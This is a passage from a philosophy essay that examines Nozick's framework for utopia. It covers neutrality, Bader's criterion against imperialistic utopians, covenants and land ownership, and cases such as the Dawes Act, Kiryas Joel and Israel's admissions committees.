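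The utopian argument also uses a different idea of coercion from the one in Parts I and II. In those parts, using force against someone counts as coercion only if it violates their rights, so a state may hold people to a contract that limits when they can leave a community. In the utopian argument, as Bader explains it, force is a problem whenever it keeps someone out of the community they would prefer, even if they signed such a contract. Suppose police remove the herders from the road in the valley. Under the first idea, whether this is coercion depends on whether the builders own the land. Under the second, it is a problem whoever owns the land, because force is keeping the herders from the life they want. So the utopian argument can count against something the minimal state is supposed to do.

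### Which rights have to come back

Nozick could close some of these gaps without relying on libertarian rights. He could rule out killing by counting the people who would be alive if nobody had killed them. He could rule out kidnapping and brainwashing by counting people's wishes about how they come to join a community and how others influence their preferences. Each repair adds a moral premise, but socialists, conservatives and libertarians can all accept a ban on murder and kidnapping, so all three could still accept the framework.

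The model already contains moral premises. Nozick gives every rational inhabitant the same power to leave, and he defines "rational" in a footnote as having the properties that give human beings their full rights. Bader denies that Nozick needs morality to stop imperialists from conquering their neighbours. Utopia must be best for each of us, he says, and it can't be if some people force others to live in ways they reject. But an imperialist could ask why utopia must be best for each of us and not just for the wise or the faithful. The answer, that everyone counts, is a moral claim, though most of Nozick's opponents already believe it.

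The gap about property is harder to close. In one possible framework, communities keep whatever land they have bought. In another, everyone has a claim to an equal share of the value of all land, so communities with more than their share must pay those with less. Both could forbid murder, kidnapping and invasion, and let people found, join and leave communities of every kind. But the second is not a minimal state, because it redistributes between communities. Nozick would object that it violates the landowners' rights, but that objection comes from Part II. He could argue instead that secure ownership makes it easier for communities to plan and experiment, but he would need evidence that this benefit outweighs what the redistribution would do for people who can't afford land.

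Nozick doesn't argue for either kind of framework at this point. He states that the framework for utopia is "equivalent to the minimal state". At the end of the chapter, he explains the minimal state's appeal in terms of individual rights and the dignity of people who have them. Bader thinks the most charitable interpretation is that Part III gives further support to a minimal state that Parts I and II have already justified.

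That interpretation gives up the independence Nozick claimed, and he has to give it up to reach the minimal state. Without libertarian rights, he can still make a good case for letting people form and leave communities under an authority that prevents killing and conquest. A socialist who rejects the entitlement theory could accept that case and still have no reason to accept Nozick's view of who owns the land the communities are built on.

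## Does the framework host its rivals better than they would host it?

A framework doesn't have to be neutral to be the fairest one on offer. Nozick could grant that a minimal state favours some ways of life and still argue that every alternative is worse in this respect. He makes a claim like this in Part III, when he tells utopians that their visions "would not fare as well" under anyone else's scheme. The argument usually takes the form of a comparison between libertarians and socialists:

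1. Under a minimal state, socialists may found communities that share everything.
2. Under a socialist state, libertarians may not found communities with private firms and free markets.
3. When people disagree about the best society, the fairest common ground is the arrangement that leaves more of them free to live by their own ideals.
4. So a minimal state is fairer common ground than a socialist state.

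If this argument works, it gives socialists a reason, independent of the entitlement theory, to accept the minimal state. Nozick provides the second premise in Part II, where he writes that a socialist society would have to forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults". He imagines melting down some of his belongings to build a machine, then offering people a weekly philosophy lecture in exchange for cranking its handle. He would soon have a private factory unless the state stopped him.

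Wolff is a critic of Nozick, but *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia* gives one of the most generous accounts of how the framework compares with its rivals. It describes a minimal state in which one group shares everything in a communist village, another gives up comfort to pursue high culture, and a third sets up a model free market. Nobody has to settle whether society as a whole should be socialist or capitalist. Wolff thinks a larger state would struggle to match this. For example, a property tax could make life impossible for people who want to be self-sufficient and have no use for the services it pays for.

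### A factory run by its workers

Permission to found a socialist community is of little use if nobody could get one started. Nozick addresses this worry in chapter 8, where he asks whether workers could run their own factory in a capitalist economy. He points out that any wealthy radical or group of workers may buy a factory, let the workers vote on its decisions, and sell its products on the open market. If people work harder for a factory they control, it may even outcompete other factories.

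Nozick also sees reasons why it might not. Workers who vote on how to use the profits will tend to neglect investments that pay off after they have left. They may also refuse to hire more workers. Suppose ten workers share a profit of 1,000, so each receives 100, and an eleventh would raise the profit to 1,060. Each share would fall to about 96, so the ten would vote against hiring him even though the factory would earn more. Nozick suggests that workers would invest for the future if each owned a share he could sell. He then breaks off with "But then", presumably because saleable shares would bring back private ownership.

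If the factory is less efficient than its rivals, its workers can pay themselves less or ask customers to pay more for the sake of social justice. If too few people are willing to do either, the factory will fail. Nozick doesn't accept lack of capital as an excuse. He argues that investors care about their own returns, not the interests of their class, so they would back a factory they expected to succeed, and that unions have enough money to start many more. He finds it "illuminating" to ask why they don't, and seems to suspect that their members don't want such factories enough. He thinks it would be harder to raise money for a private firm in a state-run economy.

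Course notes from NYU object that workers with families to support can't afford to take lower pay for more meaningful work, and that in practice the most dispiriting jobs pay the least. This is a fair criticism of Nozick's picture of workers trading wages for meaning. It weakens the comparison with socialism less, because it shows only that poor workers can make less use of the permission than rich ones. Israel's kibbutzim are better evidence than an imaginary factory of how many people want socialism enough to give something up for it.

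In a footnote to Part III, Nozick makes the more damaging concession that an experiment might not have a fair chance even if nobody forbids or attacks it. In his example, a society permits the members of a group to hold a certain job but forbids anyone to teach them the skills it requires. A socialist could similarly say that the law lets workers run the factory but also protects other people's ownership of nearly all the capital, which makes it unlikely that workers will ever run much of the economy.

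Nozick has an answer, because he wrote that the background prohibition must be illegitimate, and he thinks the rules of property are legitimate. But that judgment relies on his entitlement theory. The first premise is therefore true as a claim about what the law permits. Whether the permission amounts to a fair chance depends on the entitlement theory, which the comparison was supposed to not rely on.

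### Hopes for a whole society

Many socialists would reject a commune even if they could easily afford one. Someone who wants to live in a country where nobody's medical care depends on their income doesn't get part of what they want by joining two hundred people who share their doctors' bills. Similarly, a republican who wants to abolish the monarchy doesn't partly achieve that by moving to a village that ignores the king.

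Nozick knows that people have such wishes. He describes a "doubly total" relationship, which would cover every part of life and include everybody. He compares it to the spirit of a basketball team whose members care more about the team's play than about their own points. He answers that people may unite with anyone who shares their hopes, but may not impose their vision of unity on the rest.

G. A. Cohen, who published a book-length critique of Nozick in 1995, gave socialists a reason to resist this answer. He argued that capitalist acts between consenting adults affect people who never consented to them, including people not yet born, because a series of such exchanges can leave a few people with great wealth and the power that comes with it. If Cohen is right, a socialist who objects to a market next door may be worried about who will hold power over her children, not just offended by how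 her neighbours live.

Libertarians have hopes for the whole society too. A libertarian who believes that taxing anyone for the benefit of others violates their rights won't be satisfied just by living in an untaxed town. The minimal state gives him what he wants both for himself and for everyone, but it gives socialists only what they want for themselves.

The second premise is also too sweeping, because a socialist state doesn't have to ban markets everywhere. A federation could tax every community, guarantee everyone health care and an income, and otherwise let communities run themselves, with private firms in any that want them. Nozick himself describes a similar arrangement, a largely socialist economy in which capitalist acts are legal, when he argues against the Marxist theory of exploitation. He imagines a public sector large enough to employ everyone who wants to work in it, alongside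 private firms, and says that workers who choose the private firms are not exploited because nothing forces them to deal with capitalists.

The three arrangements compare as follows:

| | Libertarians' own community | Libertarians' hopes for everyone | Socialists' own community | Socialists' hopes for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal state | Allowed | Met | Allowed | Not met |
| Socialist state without markets | Forbidden | Not met | Allowed | Met |
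| Socialist federation with market enclaves | Allowed, but taxed | Not met | Allowed | Largely met |

The argument for the minimal state relies on comparing the first two rows and considering only what each side may do in its own community. On that comparison it succeeds, because a state that bans private enterprise everywhere treats libertarians worse than a minimal state treats socialists.

The argument is much weaker against the federation. Libertarians there get roughly what socialists get under a minimal state, a place of their own on terms they think unjust. A libertarian can fairly reply that a taxed market is not the community he wanted, and Wolff's self-sufficient farmers could say the same. But a socialist whose commune has to buy its land at market prices also gets less than she wanted. The dispute then depends on how much each side loses. A federation that takes a tenth of people's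 income might be a better host than a minimal state where land is too expensive for most communes, but one that takes two-thirds probably wouldn't be.

Wolff ultimately rejects the minimal state because he doubts that its variety would last. He quotes Peter Singer, who asked whether a community that redistributes a great deal could survive if its rich members left and the poor rushed to apply. Wolff thinks it would have to stop people from taking their wealth out and limit who could come in, which might destroy the spirit that led people to join. He adds that some choices are hard to undo. If the members of a farming community sell their land to become corporate raiders, they may not be able to afford land again later. He thinks communities would grow more alike, as city centres have, and the framework would drift towards nineteenth-century capitalism even if nobody wanted that.

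Wolff cites no communities to support this prediction. If he is right, though, the federation has an advantage, because a surgeon who leaves an egalitarian town for a market enclave would still pay the federation's tax. She would gain less by leaving, and the town's poorer members would keep some of her support.

### Utopians who want to rule others

Nozick treats the opposition of imperialistic utopians, who would force their ideal on everyone, as a minor drawback, but there may be many of them. Borders, a libertarian who admires the framework, speculates in *Subversive Innovation* that most people who take an interest in politics are imperialistic utopians, even in the United States. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal. But if the label fits anyone who wants a law to bind people who disagree with it, the framework excludes a good deal of ordinary politics.

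Several critics have argued that Nozick has no neutral reason for excluding the framework's rivals. Fowler, in *Stability and Utopia; A Critique of Nozick’s Framework Argument*, observes that for communities that reject it, "the minimal state is forcing its ideals on them". Eric Mack, a libertarian philosopher, made a related point in an otherwise admiring review of Nozick's book for *Reason* magazine. He noted that the argument for the framework recognises people as utopians only if they value coercion neither for its own sake nor as a necessary step towards utopia. Mack concluded that the argument isn't fully independent of the belief in voluntary relations at the heart of natural rights theory.

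Hailwood's *Exploring Nozick* (1996) also argues that Nozick needs moral premises to deal with imperialists. According to the bookseller Blackwell's, Hailwood's wider concern is how hard it is to justify neutrality on more than pragmatic grounds without presupposing a partisan ideal.

Bader gives the most careful reply to these critics. He begins by distinguishing imperialistic communities from imperialistic behaviour. Suppose a sect believes that everyone should obey its prophet. Under the framework, its members can found a town, obey the prophet in everything, and keep hoping the world will follow, but they can't conquer the next town. Bader thinks Fowler and others wrongly supposed that the framework outlaws the sect itself.

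He then separates people's preferences about their own community, which he calls self-regarding, from their preferences about other people's communities or the framework as a whole. The sect's wish to obey the prophet is self-regarding, and the framework allows its members to satisfy it. Their wish that everyone else obey him is other-regarding, and the framework doesn't guarantee that it will come true.

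Bader concedes Fowler's point about the framework itself. Any framework, including the minimal state, imposes its ideals on people who would prefer a different one. Even having no framework would satisfy only anarchists. Bader claims only that the minimal state leaves room for every self-regarding preference.

Bader argues that a neighbour's wish to be left alone should count for more than the sect's wish to convert him by force. Utopia has to be the best world for each person in it, he says, so it can take account only of preferences that everyone could satisfy together. He thinks this co-satisfiability criterion lets Nozick rule out conquest without any moral premise. Two sects that each want the whole world to follow their own prophet can't both get their way, but both can follow their own prophet at home. Bader claims that self-regarding preferences are the largest set that everyone could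 in principle satisfy together, unless we choose arbitrarily between preferences.

The reply works well against the charge that Nozick simply dislikes imperialists, because the criterion restrains liberals too. A liberal who wants every village to have free speech has no more right to impose it than the sect has to impose its own way of life.

However, self-regarding preferences can also conflict. Suppose a woman wants to rule her own community. Her preference is about her own community, but she can't satisfy it unless other people are willing to be her subjects. Bader could reply that a hundred such women could all rule if enough people wanted to obey them, whereas two sects that each want the whole world could never both have it. That reply might work in Nozick's thought experiment, where people can imagine worlds full of new inhabitants. But in a real population where many people want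 to rule and few want to obey, people's preferences about their own communities conflict as directly as those of the two sects.

### Hermits, animals and slaves

Three examples test whether the criterion draws the line in the right place. In the first, a dozen hermits want to live by a rule of silence and have no opinion about how anyone else should live. All their preferences are self-regarding, so Bader's argument applies to them. The minimal state lets them keep their rule, while a larger state might send them school inspectors or tax them for services they don't want. If all utopians were like the hermits, the case for the framework would be very strong.

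In the second example, a group wants nobody anywhere to kill animals. The framework lets the group found a town without meat, but leaves the next town free to build a slaughterhouse. By Bader's criterion, the group's wish is other-regarding and has to give way to what the people in the next town want for themselves. Nozick similarly writes that knowing others live differently may make people very unhappy, but that this doesn't mean anyone has harmed them.

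The members of the group would reply that they object to the wrong done to the animals, not to their own distress. Animals can't found a community or move to a better one. The criterion counts the preferences of those who belong to communities, so someone must first decide who belongs. If a pig counted as a person does, a ban on slaughter would protect it from the butcher, just as the framework protects the sect's neighbours. The framework instead lets each community decide whether to allow slaughter, which may be right but isn't neutral in this dispute.

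The third group, the abolitionists, opposes slavery in every community. When the slaves want to leave, the framework also rules out their enslavement, because people who are held by force are not in the community they prefer. But this result depends only on the slaves' preference, and the abolitionists' own objection plays no part in it.

This matters when the slaves aren't trying to leave. Nozick believes a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, though he acknowledges that other writers disagree. If that person later regrets it, he would be free to leave under the utopian argument but bound by the contract under Nozick's theory of rights. If he never regrets it, the abolitionists have no standing to object under either view.

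Bader's criterion therefore treats the abolitionists the same way as bigots who can't bear a mosque in the next valley. Both groups have strong preferences about communities they don't belong to, and both have to put up with what happens there. Most people would say that the abolitionists have a good reason to interfere and the bigots don't. That judgement may well be correct, but it depends on a view about what people owe one another, and the distinction between self-regarding and other-regarding preferences was meant to make such views unnecessary.

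### Is the line itself neutral?

The line is impartial in one respect, because it applies regardless of whether a preference is religious or secular, socialist or capitalist. But it burdens some people more than others. The hermits lose nothing. People who believe that justice requires something of everybody, such as socialists, abolitionists and opponents of killing animals, may live by their beliefs in their own communities but must give up requiring the same of everyone else, which is the part they care about most. Bader's criterion also sets aside libertarians' beliefs about how everyone should treat everyone else, but the minimal state happens to put those beliefs into practice.

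People can also disagree about which preferences are self-regarding. Suppose a socialist says that her community is her country, and that she wants it to share its wealth equally. Described this way, her preference is about her own community, just like the hermits' preference for silence. Bader could reply that her opponents belong to the same country and want something else for it, so they can all be satisfied only if they divide into separate communities. But they would then have to decide who moves and who keeps the hospitals and farmland. The line between self-regarding and other-regarding preferences is clear once people live in separate communities, but they disagree partly about where one community ends and the next begins.

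## Can communities control land, membership and what outsiders do nearby?

Nozick lets a kibbutz, but not a state, make everyone share equally, partly because kibbutz members meet every day and partly because they can jointly own their land. Joint owners may decide "as a body" what rules apply on their land, so a rule that everyone must give a tenth of their income to the poor could be legitimate on the kibbutz but not in the country around it.

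Nozick says that daily contact and joint ownership generally go together, but they do not always. Three hundred people with separate houses along one street may meet every day and own nothing in common. Fifty thousand people may rent from a single landlord, and most of them will be strangers to one another. Nozick says in a footnote to chapter 8 that if a landlord starts a private town on land he acquired justly, the people who move there or later choose to remain have no right to a say in how he runs it unless his own procedures give them one.

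The footnote is part of Nozick's argument against a right to a say in whatever importantly affects one's life. He points out that the members of one of Arturo Toscanini's orchestras would have had to look for other work if the conductor had retired, and denies that this entitled them to vote on his retirement. Tenants of a private town likewise have no right to vote on their landlord's decisions. The landlord may ban alcohol or close the churches, though a government elected by the same fifty thousand people may do neither. A community's power to bind everyone therefore comes from ownership, and daily contact matters much less than Nozick's discussion of the kibbutz suggests.

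### The village street

Nozick finds the case of people with separate houses harder. He asks whether the majority in a small village may forbid things they find offensive on the public streets, such as nudity, or a mixed-race couple holding hands. If they may require clothing, may they also require everyone to wear a badge certifying that the wearer has given a share of his income to the needy, because they find it offensive to look at people without one? He can't see where a majority would get such a right. The alternative is to have no public streets, but he had noted in Part I that someone could then trap a neighbour by buying all the land around him. He thinks his version of a condition he takes from John Locke, that acquiring property must not leave others worse off, could prevent this. He says he doesn't see his way clearly through these questions, and leaves them unresolved.

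Nozick's framework makes it easier for communities founded on purpose to enforce their customs than for communities that grew without a plan, which include most villages. A sect that buys a farm can write its dress code into the deed before anyone moves in. A fishing village may have kept equally strict customs for three centuries, but if each family owns its own house and nobody owns the road, it's unclear whether the villagers may enforce those customs outside their own homes.

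The herders in the valley are in a worse position than the villagers, because they want to control land that other people legally own. They may say that their people have always lived there, but Nozick rejects the principle that long use or occupation gives a person a right to something. In his example, you lend your bus to a group for a year and they come to depend on it, but their dependence gives them no claim to it when you ask for it back. This is convincing about borrowers, but the herders never borrowed the valley. To make that point, they have to argue that their ancestors were its first owners, which is a claim about title rather than long use. Whether the titles that communities start with are just is a separate question. If the herders lose the argument about title, their homeland has the same status in the framework as any other land that belongs to someone else.

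### Keeping a territory whole

Some communities need an unbroken stretch of land under one set of rules. Nozick considers whether separate owners could achieve this by agreement. For example, they could all require anyone who lives on their land to give a fixed share of income to the poor, which would have the same effect as a law. But he thinks such a coalition would be impossible to maintain, even with boycotts, because "unanimity is only as strong as its weakest link" and outsiders would tempt some owners to defect.

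A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that each of 1,000 owners keeps the agreement with probability 0.999, and that their decisions are independent. The probability that all of them keep it is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 0.37. The result depends heavily on the number of owners:

| Owners | All keep it, if each does with probability 0.999 | All keep it, if each does with probability 0.99 |
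|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |

For 1,000 owners to have a 95 per cent chance of staying unanimous, each can have only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of defecting. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defecting in any given year, the chance that they stay unanimous for ten years is about 1 in 22,000.

Real owners' decisions aren't independent. Friends may encourage each other to keep an agreement, or one sale may prompt others. The harm a single defector can do also matters. If each of 1,000 owners has a 0.999 chance of keeping the agreement, on average one will defect. An agreement to support the poor would still collect nearly all the money, but if one owner allowed a road through the valley, it could end the herders' migrations.

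Even the agreement to support the poor is less secure than this suggests. If it takes a tenth of everyone's income, a household earning 200,000 a year would save 20,000 by living on the one exempt plot, and would pay the owner extra rent to live there. That plot becomes more valuable as the other owners keep the agreement more faithfully, so the probability of 0.999 would fall as the coalition came closer to succeeding.

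Elsewhere in Part II, Nozick suggests that people who will give only if others do can sign a contract that binds them only if the others give. Landowners could likewise sign a covenant that takes effect only when all 1,000 have signed, so that no owner gives up the right to build while the neighbours keep theirs. But an owner who has no interest in the scheme can still refuse to sign, and the last owner to sign can demand a very high price.

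If everyone does sign, the minimal state will enforce the contract, so the original owners can't simply change their minds. But they may sell their land, or leave it when they die, to people who never signed. Lawyers have two main ways of dealing with this. Under a covenant that runs with the land, the owners give up a right, such as the right to build, and later owners don't have it either. Under a trust, a single body holds the title and the members have only a right to live there, so no member can sell part of the territory, although the trustees might.

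Nozick's theory seems to allow both. If I may sell a field, it seems I may also sell it without the right to build on it. The buyer can hardly complain, because he knew about the restriction and presumably paid less. But both devices let the founders make rules for people who aren't born yet. A parliament can repeal its laws, whereas a perpetual covenant among 1,000 owners may last until all their successors agree to end it. The herders could protect their valley this way only if the owners of the strip agreed to join or sell. Someone who later inherited part of the valley might then find the rule as hard to escape as any law.

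A covenant also needs a state willing to enforce it. In 1911, thirty of the thirty-nine owners along a stretch of Labadie Avenue in St. Louis agreed to bar Black and Asian people from living in their houses for the next fifty years. The covenant didn't bind the other nine owners. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court ruled that courts could not enforce such covenants. A minimal state, which enforces contracts whatever their purpose, would presumably have enforced this one. If it refused, it would have to judge which communities deserve to control their territory, and Nozick wants it to leave that judgement to the people who join them.

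### What happened when reservations became private plots

Before the Dawes Act of 1887, Native American tribes ran their reservations as sovereign nations, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The National Library of Medicine's *1887* explains that the act divided this jointly held land into individual plots, usually of 160, 80 or 40 acres. The government declared the remaining land surplus and offered it for sale. The aim was to dissolve tribal landholding and leadership, at a time when many Americans believed they should "civilize" Indians by ending their communal way of life.

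By 1934, the government had divided 118 of 213 reservations, according to the encyclopedia entry *Dawes General Allotment Act*. Native American land covered 138 million acres in 1887. In 1934, 48 million acres remained according to FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, or 52 million according to the encyclopedia, a loss of between 62 and 65 per cent.

Nozick would condemn the government for imposing the Dawes Act, because on his principles a tribe that justly owned its land could have kept it in common forever. The act also fails the test of neutral justification, because its supporters thought farming private plots was a better way of life than the tribes' own. Since the act was imposed, the acreage figures don't show how quickly a community breaks up when its members are free to choose.

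But they do include some land that individuals sold. The government first held each plot in trust for its new owner, who received full title and could sell once the trust period ended. The encyclopedia lists these sales, along with the surplus land, as a cause of the loss. FEMA adds that some owners were swindled. When a family sold its plot, whether because it was poor or because someone cheated it, its neighbours also lost part of the territory they had shared. In 1934 Congress passed the Indian Reorganization Act, which restored tribal authority over reservations and returned the remaining land to tribal ownership.

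Nozick's framework would have protected the tribes' joint title, if a court recognised it. But the tribes had also governed their reservations, and the framework allows no such authority over a territory. Once a plot inside a reservation belonged to an outsider, the tribe could no longer make rules for it. Under the framework, the tribe could regain control only by buying the plot back or persuading the owner to accept its rules.

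### Who may join

A community that owns its land jointly can control its membership by refusing to let outsiders live there. Where members own their homes separately, any member can let a stranger in by selling, so closed membership has the same weakness as the owners' coalition. In either case, the framework permits the community to turn people away for any reason.

Michael Walzer gave a reason to expect a great deal of this. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he notes that people in a liberal state can usually enter a neighbourhood without anyone's permission, and argues that neighbourhoods can be this open only because countries can limit who enters. If a state stopped controlling its borders, people who cared about their local culture and politics would start controlling the borders of their neighbourhoods, creating "a thousand petty fortresses". Only a global state strong enough to overpower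 local communities could tear those down.

This applies to Nozick's framework because a minimal state has little authority to close its borders. Joseph Carens argued in *Aliens and Citizens* (1987) that a Nozickian state can only enforce the rights of individual landowners at the border. Since the citizens don't jointly own the country, they have no right to keep out a foreigner whom some owner is willing to house or employ. If Walzer and Carens are both right, communities in the framework will have to exclude outsiders themselves. A village that wants to keep its character while welcoming anyone who likes the place will then find this harder than it would in a state that limits immigration.

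How far Walzer's prediction holds probably depends on what a community's members share. Neighbours who share only a street may not mind who moves in, while a commune with equal incomes has to worry about each newcomer.

Israel provides some evidence about closed villages, though it isn't a state with open borders. A 2011 law let small communities on state land in the Negev and Galilee require newcomers to get approval from an admissions committee, as the Supreme Court of Israel's *Sabah v. The Knesset* (2014) explains. Adalah, a legal centre for Israel's Arab minority that has challenged the law in court, translates the main provisions in *Admissions Committees Law*. Each committee has five members: two from the town, and the others usually from the regional council, the settlement movement the town belongs to, and either the Jewish Agency or the World Zionist Organization. It may reject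 a candidate who is unsuited to the community's social life or to its "social-cultural fabric". The law also forbids discrimination, but the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Admissions Committees Ruling* argues that such vague criteria encourage residents to choose people like themselves, leaving out minorities, immigrants and poorer applicants.

The law followed a dispute over Katzir, a Jewish town that had refused to sell a plot to an Arab couple, the Qa'adans, because they were not Jewish. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled for the couple because the town stood on state land, and the state could not discriminate in allocating it. Adalah and others later asked the court to strike down the 2011 law, but in 2014 the court dismissed their petitions by five votes to four. The majority thought it was too early to tell whether the law violated constitutional rights, while the four dissenters considered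 it wholly or partly unconstitutional.

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, extended the law in July 2023 by 42 votes to 11, according to Adalah's *Knesset Approves Expansion of Admission Committees Law Further Entrenching Racial Segregation* (2023). The law originally limited committees to towns with up to 400 households. Towns with up to 700 may now have them if a special body approves, and from 2028 a minister may allow them in larger towns. The amendment also added towns outside the Negev and Galilee on a map of national priority areas. Nine organisations petitioned against the amendment. Adalah's *Supreme Court Issues Order Nisi to Knesset and Government Authorities* (2024) reports that on 26 May 2024 the court ordered the Knesset and two other public bodies to explain why the amendment should not be cancelled.

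By Adalah's count, the law applies to 437 localities, more than 41 per cent of all those in Israel, and allows committees in regional councils that cover about 80 per cent of the country's territory. These figures overstate how much housing is closed, because the localities are small and much of the territory lies outside them. But the number of communities that exclude the same people still matters. If one village turns an Arab family away, the family can live almost anywhere else, but it has far fewer choices if hundreds of villages do the same. Under Nozick's framework, each refusal is judged separately, and none is wrong if the villagers own their land.

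The case also shows that a closed state isn't enough to keep neighbourhoods open, though Walzer may be right that it is necessary. Israel controls immigration closely, yet it lets hundreds of villages screen fellow citizens who want to move in.

These villages stand on state land and operate under a state law, with a representative of a national organisation on each committee. A libertarian could fairly object that none of this would exist in a minimal state. But the Qa'adans won because the land belonged to the state. If the residents of Katzir had owned all of it jointly, the framework would have let them refuse the couple openly, without needing a committee or having to cite the village's social fabric.

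### What the neighbours do

A community can own all its land, choose all its members and still fail because of what happens on neighbouring land. The framework protects it against force and theft, but not against a bright shopping centre or a noisy highway that violates nobody's rights. The community can try to buy the neighbouring land, or pay the owners to promise not to build. It can also organise a boycott, and Nozick considers even secondary boycotts legitimate. The herders could therefore refuse to trade with anyone who does business with the road builders, though this would work only if enough people cared about trading with herders.

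Buying a buffer is especially expensive for small communities. Suppose a square village covers 320 acres, or half a square mile, and wants a half-mile buffer on every side. It would have to buy about 1,550 more acres, nearly five times its own area. A square territory a hundred times as large would need a half-mile buffer equal to less than a third of its own area. At the same price per acre, the village would pay about sixteen times as much as the larger territory in proportion to its size.

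The figure of 320 acres comes from Kiryas Joel, a village in New York State whose residents belong to the Satmar, a strict Hasidic Jewish sect. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Board of Ed. of Kiryas Joel v. Grumet* (1994), most of the surviving Satmars settled in Brooklyn after the Second World War. In the 1970s they bought an undeveloped subdivision in the town of Monroe and began to build. *Board of Education of Kiryas Joel Village*, an account from the University of Southern California's law school, reports that they wanted dense housing for large and mostly poor families, and that their suburban neighbours hated the idea. During the zoning dispute that followed, the Satmars petitioned to form their own village, which could make its own zoning rules. State law gave almost any group of residents the right to do this.

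Neighbours who didn't want to join the new village objected, so the negotiators drew its boundary around only the land that Satmars owned and lived on. The New Republic's *Village People* reports that the surveyor's first draft accidentally included three or four people who weren't Hasidim, so he had to redraw it. The village was established in 1977 and had about 8,500 residents by 1994.

In 1989 the state legislature also gave Kiryas Joel its own school district. Most of the village's children went to private religious schools, but these didn't provide the special education that children with disabilities needed. Only one of those children was still attending the surrounding district's public schools. The Supreme Court struck down the village's district because the legislature had in effect given political power to a group it had chosen by religion. The Court was also concerned that other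 groups might not get the same favour. But it said that a religious group could exercise political power if the state conferred that power without regard to religion. The ruling therefore left the village itself in place, since it existed under a general law.

In a minimal state, the zoning dispute would not have happened, because the town could not have told the Satmars how densely to build on their own land. This is an important point in favour of Nozick's framework. In Monroe, local control restricted the unusual community, although people usually imagine it as a way for such communities to protect themselves from outsiders. The Satmars would have lost the powers of a village government, but could have replaced many of them by holding the 320 acres jointly. Their neighbours also had a way of life to protect, one of large gardens and quiet roads, but they could have protected it only by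 buying the subdivision first or persuading its owner to accept a covenant.

### Equal terms for every buyer

Libertarians can reply to all these cases that anyone may buy land, whatever they believe. A seller who dislikes the Satmars still has a reason to take their money, and an unpopular minority can often buy a farm in a place where it could never win an election. Prices also make each community consider what it keeps from other people. If the road would be worth ten million to those who want to use it, then protecting the valley costs them ten million, and it seems reasonable to ask the herders to give up something comparable, as a monastery must when it wants a larger cloister.

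This is a strong defence of equal treatment, and it answers critics who say that the framework privileges some religion or ideal. It works less well when communities differ in how much land they need and whether any other land would do. The monks can look at another farm if the owner of the first asks too much. Nomads need a larger area, and the herders need this valley because their rites are tied to it. The owners of the strip know this and can charge the herders more than they could charge a buyer who can go elsewhere, even though the law treats both buyers alike.

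The herders might instead ask for authority over the whole valley, like the authority tribes had over their reservations. They could then stop the road without buying the strip, but they would be imposing their way of life on owners who had never agreed to it. Nozick would object, and the owners would have a serious grievance if they had bought the land in good faith. In a market, the herders would have to buy the strip rather than force their rules on the owners. But their ability to pay depends on what they owned before the bidding started, and they may own little because someone took the strip from their grandparents.

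## Who owns what when the communities form?

Every community needs land. Herbert Spencer, a nineteenth-century philosopher who defended individual liberty, saw that this could be a problem for people who share his views. According to Wolff, he observed that if private owners held all the land, people without any would have no right even to put their feet on the ground. In his early work, Spencer concluded that liberty requires the state to control property. Nozick's framework lets people without land found any community they like, but only if some owner will sell or rent them a site.

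Suppose a hundred people live on an island with a hundred equally good plots. Fifty of them, the northerners, want to live by one set of rules, and the other fifty, the southerners, want to live by another. Each community needs one plot per member, so there is exactly enough land for both. But the northerners own ninety plots and the southerners own ten. The southerners have room for only ten of their members, and to settle the other forty they must buy or rent plots on the northerners' terms.

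To see what those terms might be, suppose that one person working one plot produces 100 a year. A southerner without land can work for a northerner at a wage of 70. The northerner keeps the other 30, so he will want at least 30 a year to rent her the plot instead. At that rent she would still keep 70, and she might pay as much as 50 to live under her own community's rules. The rent will therefore fall between 30 and 50, and the forty rents will total between 1,200 and 2,000 a year, out of the 5,000 that the southern community produces. The more the southerners care about their community, the more rent the northerners can charge.

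A libertarian might say that the southerners lack money, not freedom. Cohen, the socialist critic of Nozick, rejected this distinction. If a southerner starts digging on a spare plot, the police will remove her unless she has paid the rent. Her lack of money exposes her to interference by other people, which is what libertarians usually mean by a lack of freedom. Nozick could answer that she never had a right to be there, but as with the herders on the road, that depends on who owns the land. He therefore needs to explain how the northerners came to own their ninety plots.

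### The Lockean proviso

Nozick starts from Locke's view that people come to own unowned land by mixing their labour with it. He asks whether an astronaut who clears a place on Mars would own the plot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. He also asks why mixing your labour with land should make the land yours instead of just losing you the labour, since you don't come to own the sea by pouring your tomato juice into it. Nozick never replaces Locke's account with his own, but he fairly points out that his opponents need an account too. If the southerners say that the islanders jointly own the island, they have to explain why people who live there have rights over it that people elsewhere lack.

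Nozick is more definite about one condition on taking land. Locke required people to leave "enough and as good" for others. On a strict reading, this would rule out all permanent property once land became scarce. The person who takes the last free plot leaves none for the next person, so he may not take it. But then the person who took the plot before that left him none he could permissibly take, and so wronged him. The same reasoning applies to each earlier owner, back to the first.

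Nozick therefore adopts a weaker condition, the Lockean proviso. An appropriation may leave others with nothing to appropriate, but losing the use of the thing must not make them worse off overall. If it would, the owner must compensate them. The proviso also limits what owners may do later. If every other water hole in a desert dries up, the owner of the last one can't charge whatever he likes, and the owner of an island can't order a castaway off it as a trespasser. By contrast, a researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it, because he hasn't left anyone else short of those chemicals.

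Whether the proviso entitles the southerners to anything depends on the baseline we compare their situation with. Suppose if nobody owned the land, each islander would produce only 60 a year, because few people would improve a plot that others could use. A southerner who earns 70 in wages is then better off than she would be without private property, and the northerners owe her nothing. But if everyone owned one plot, she would produce 100, so against that baseline she is 30 worse off. Nozick says fixing the baseline needs more investigation than he can give it, but he calls it low and believes that a free market won't actually violate the proviso. Wolff notes that some writers have used the same principle to defend extensive welfare rights.

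Even a generous baseline might not give the southerners any land. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, whether the proviso is met depends on people's overall welfare, and owners who acquired their land justly may keep it if they compensate those whom the system of property leaves worse off. Forty southerners could therefore receive full compensation and still have no land on which to found a community.

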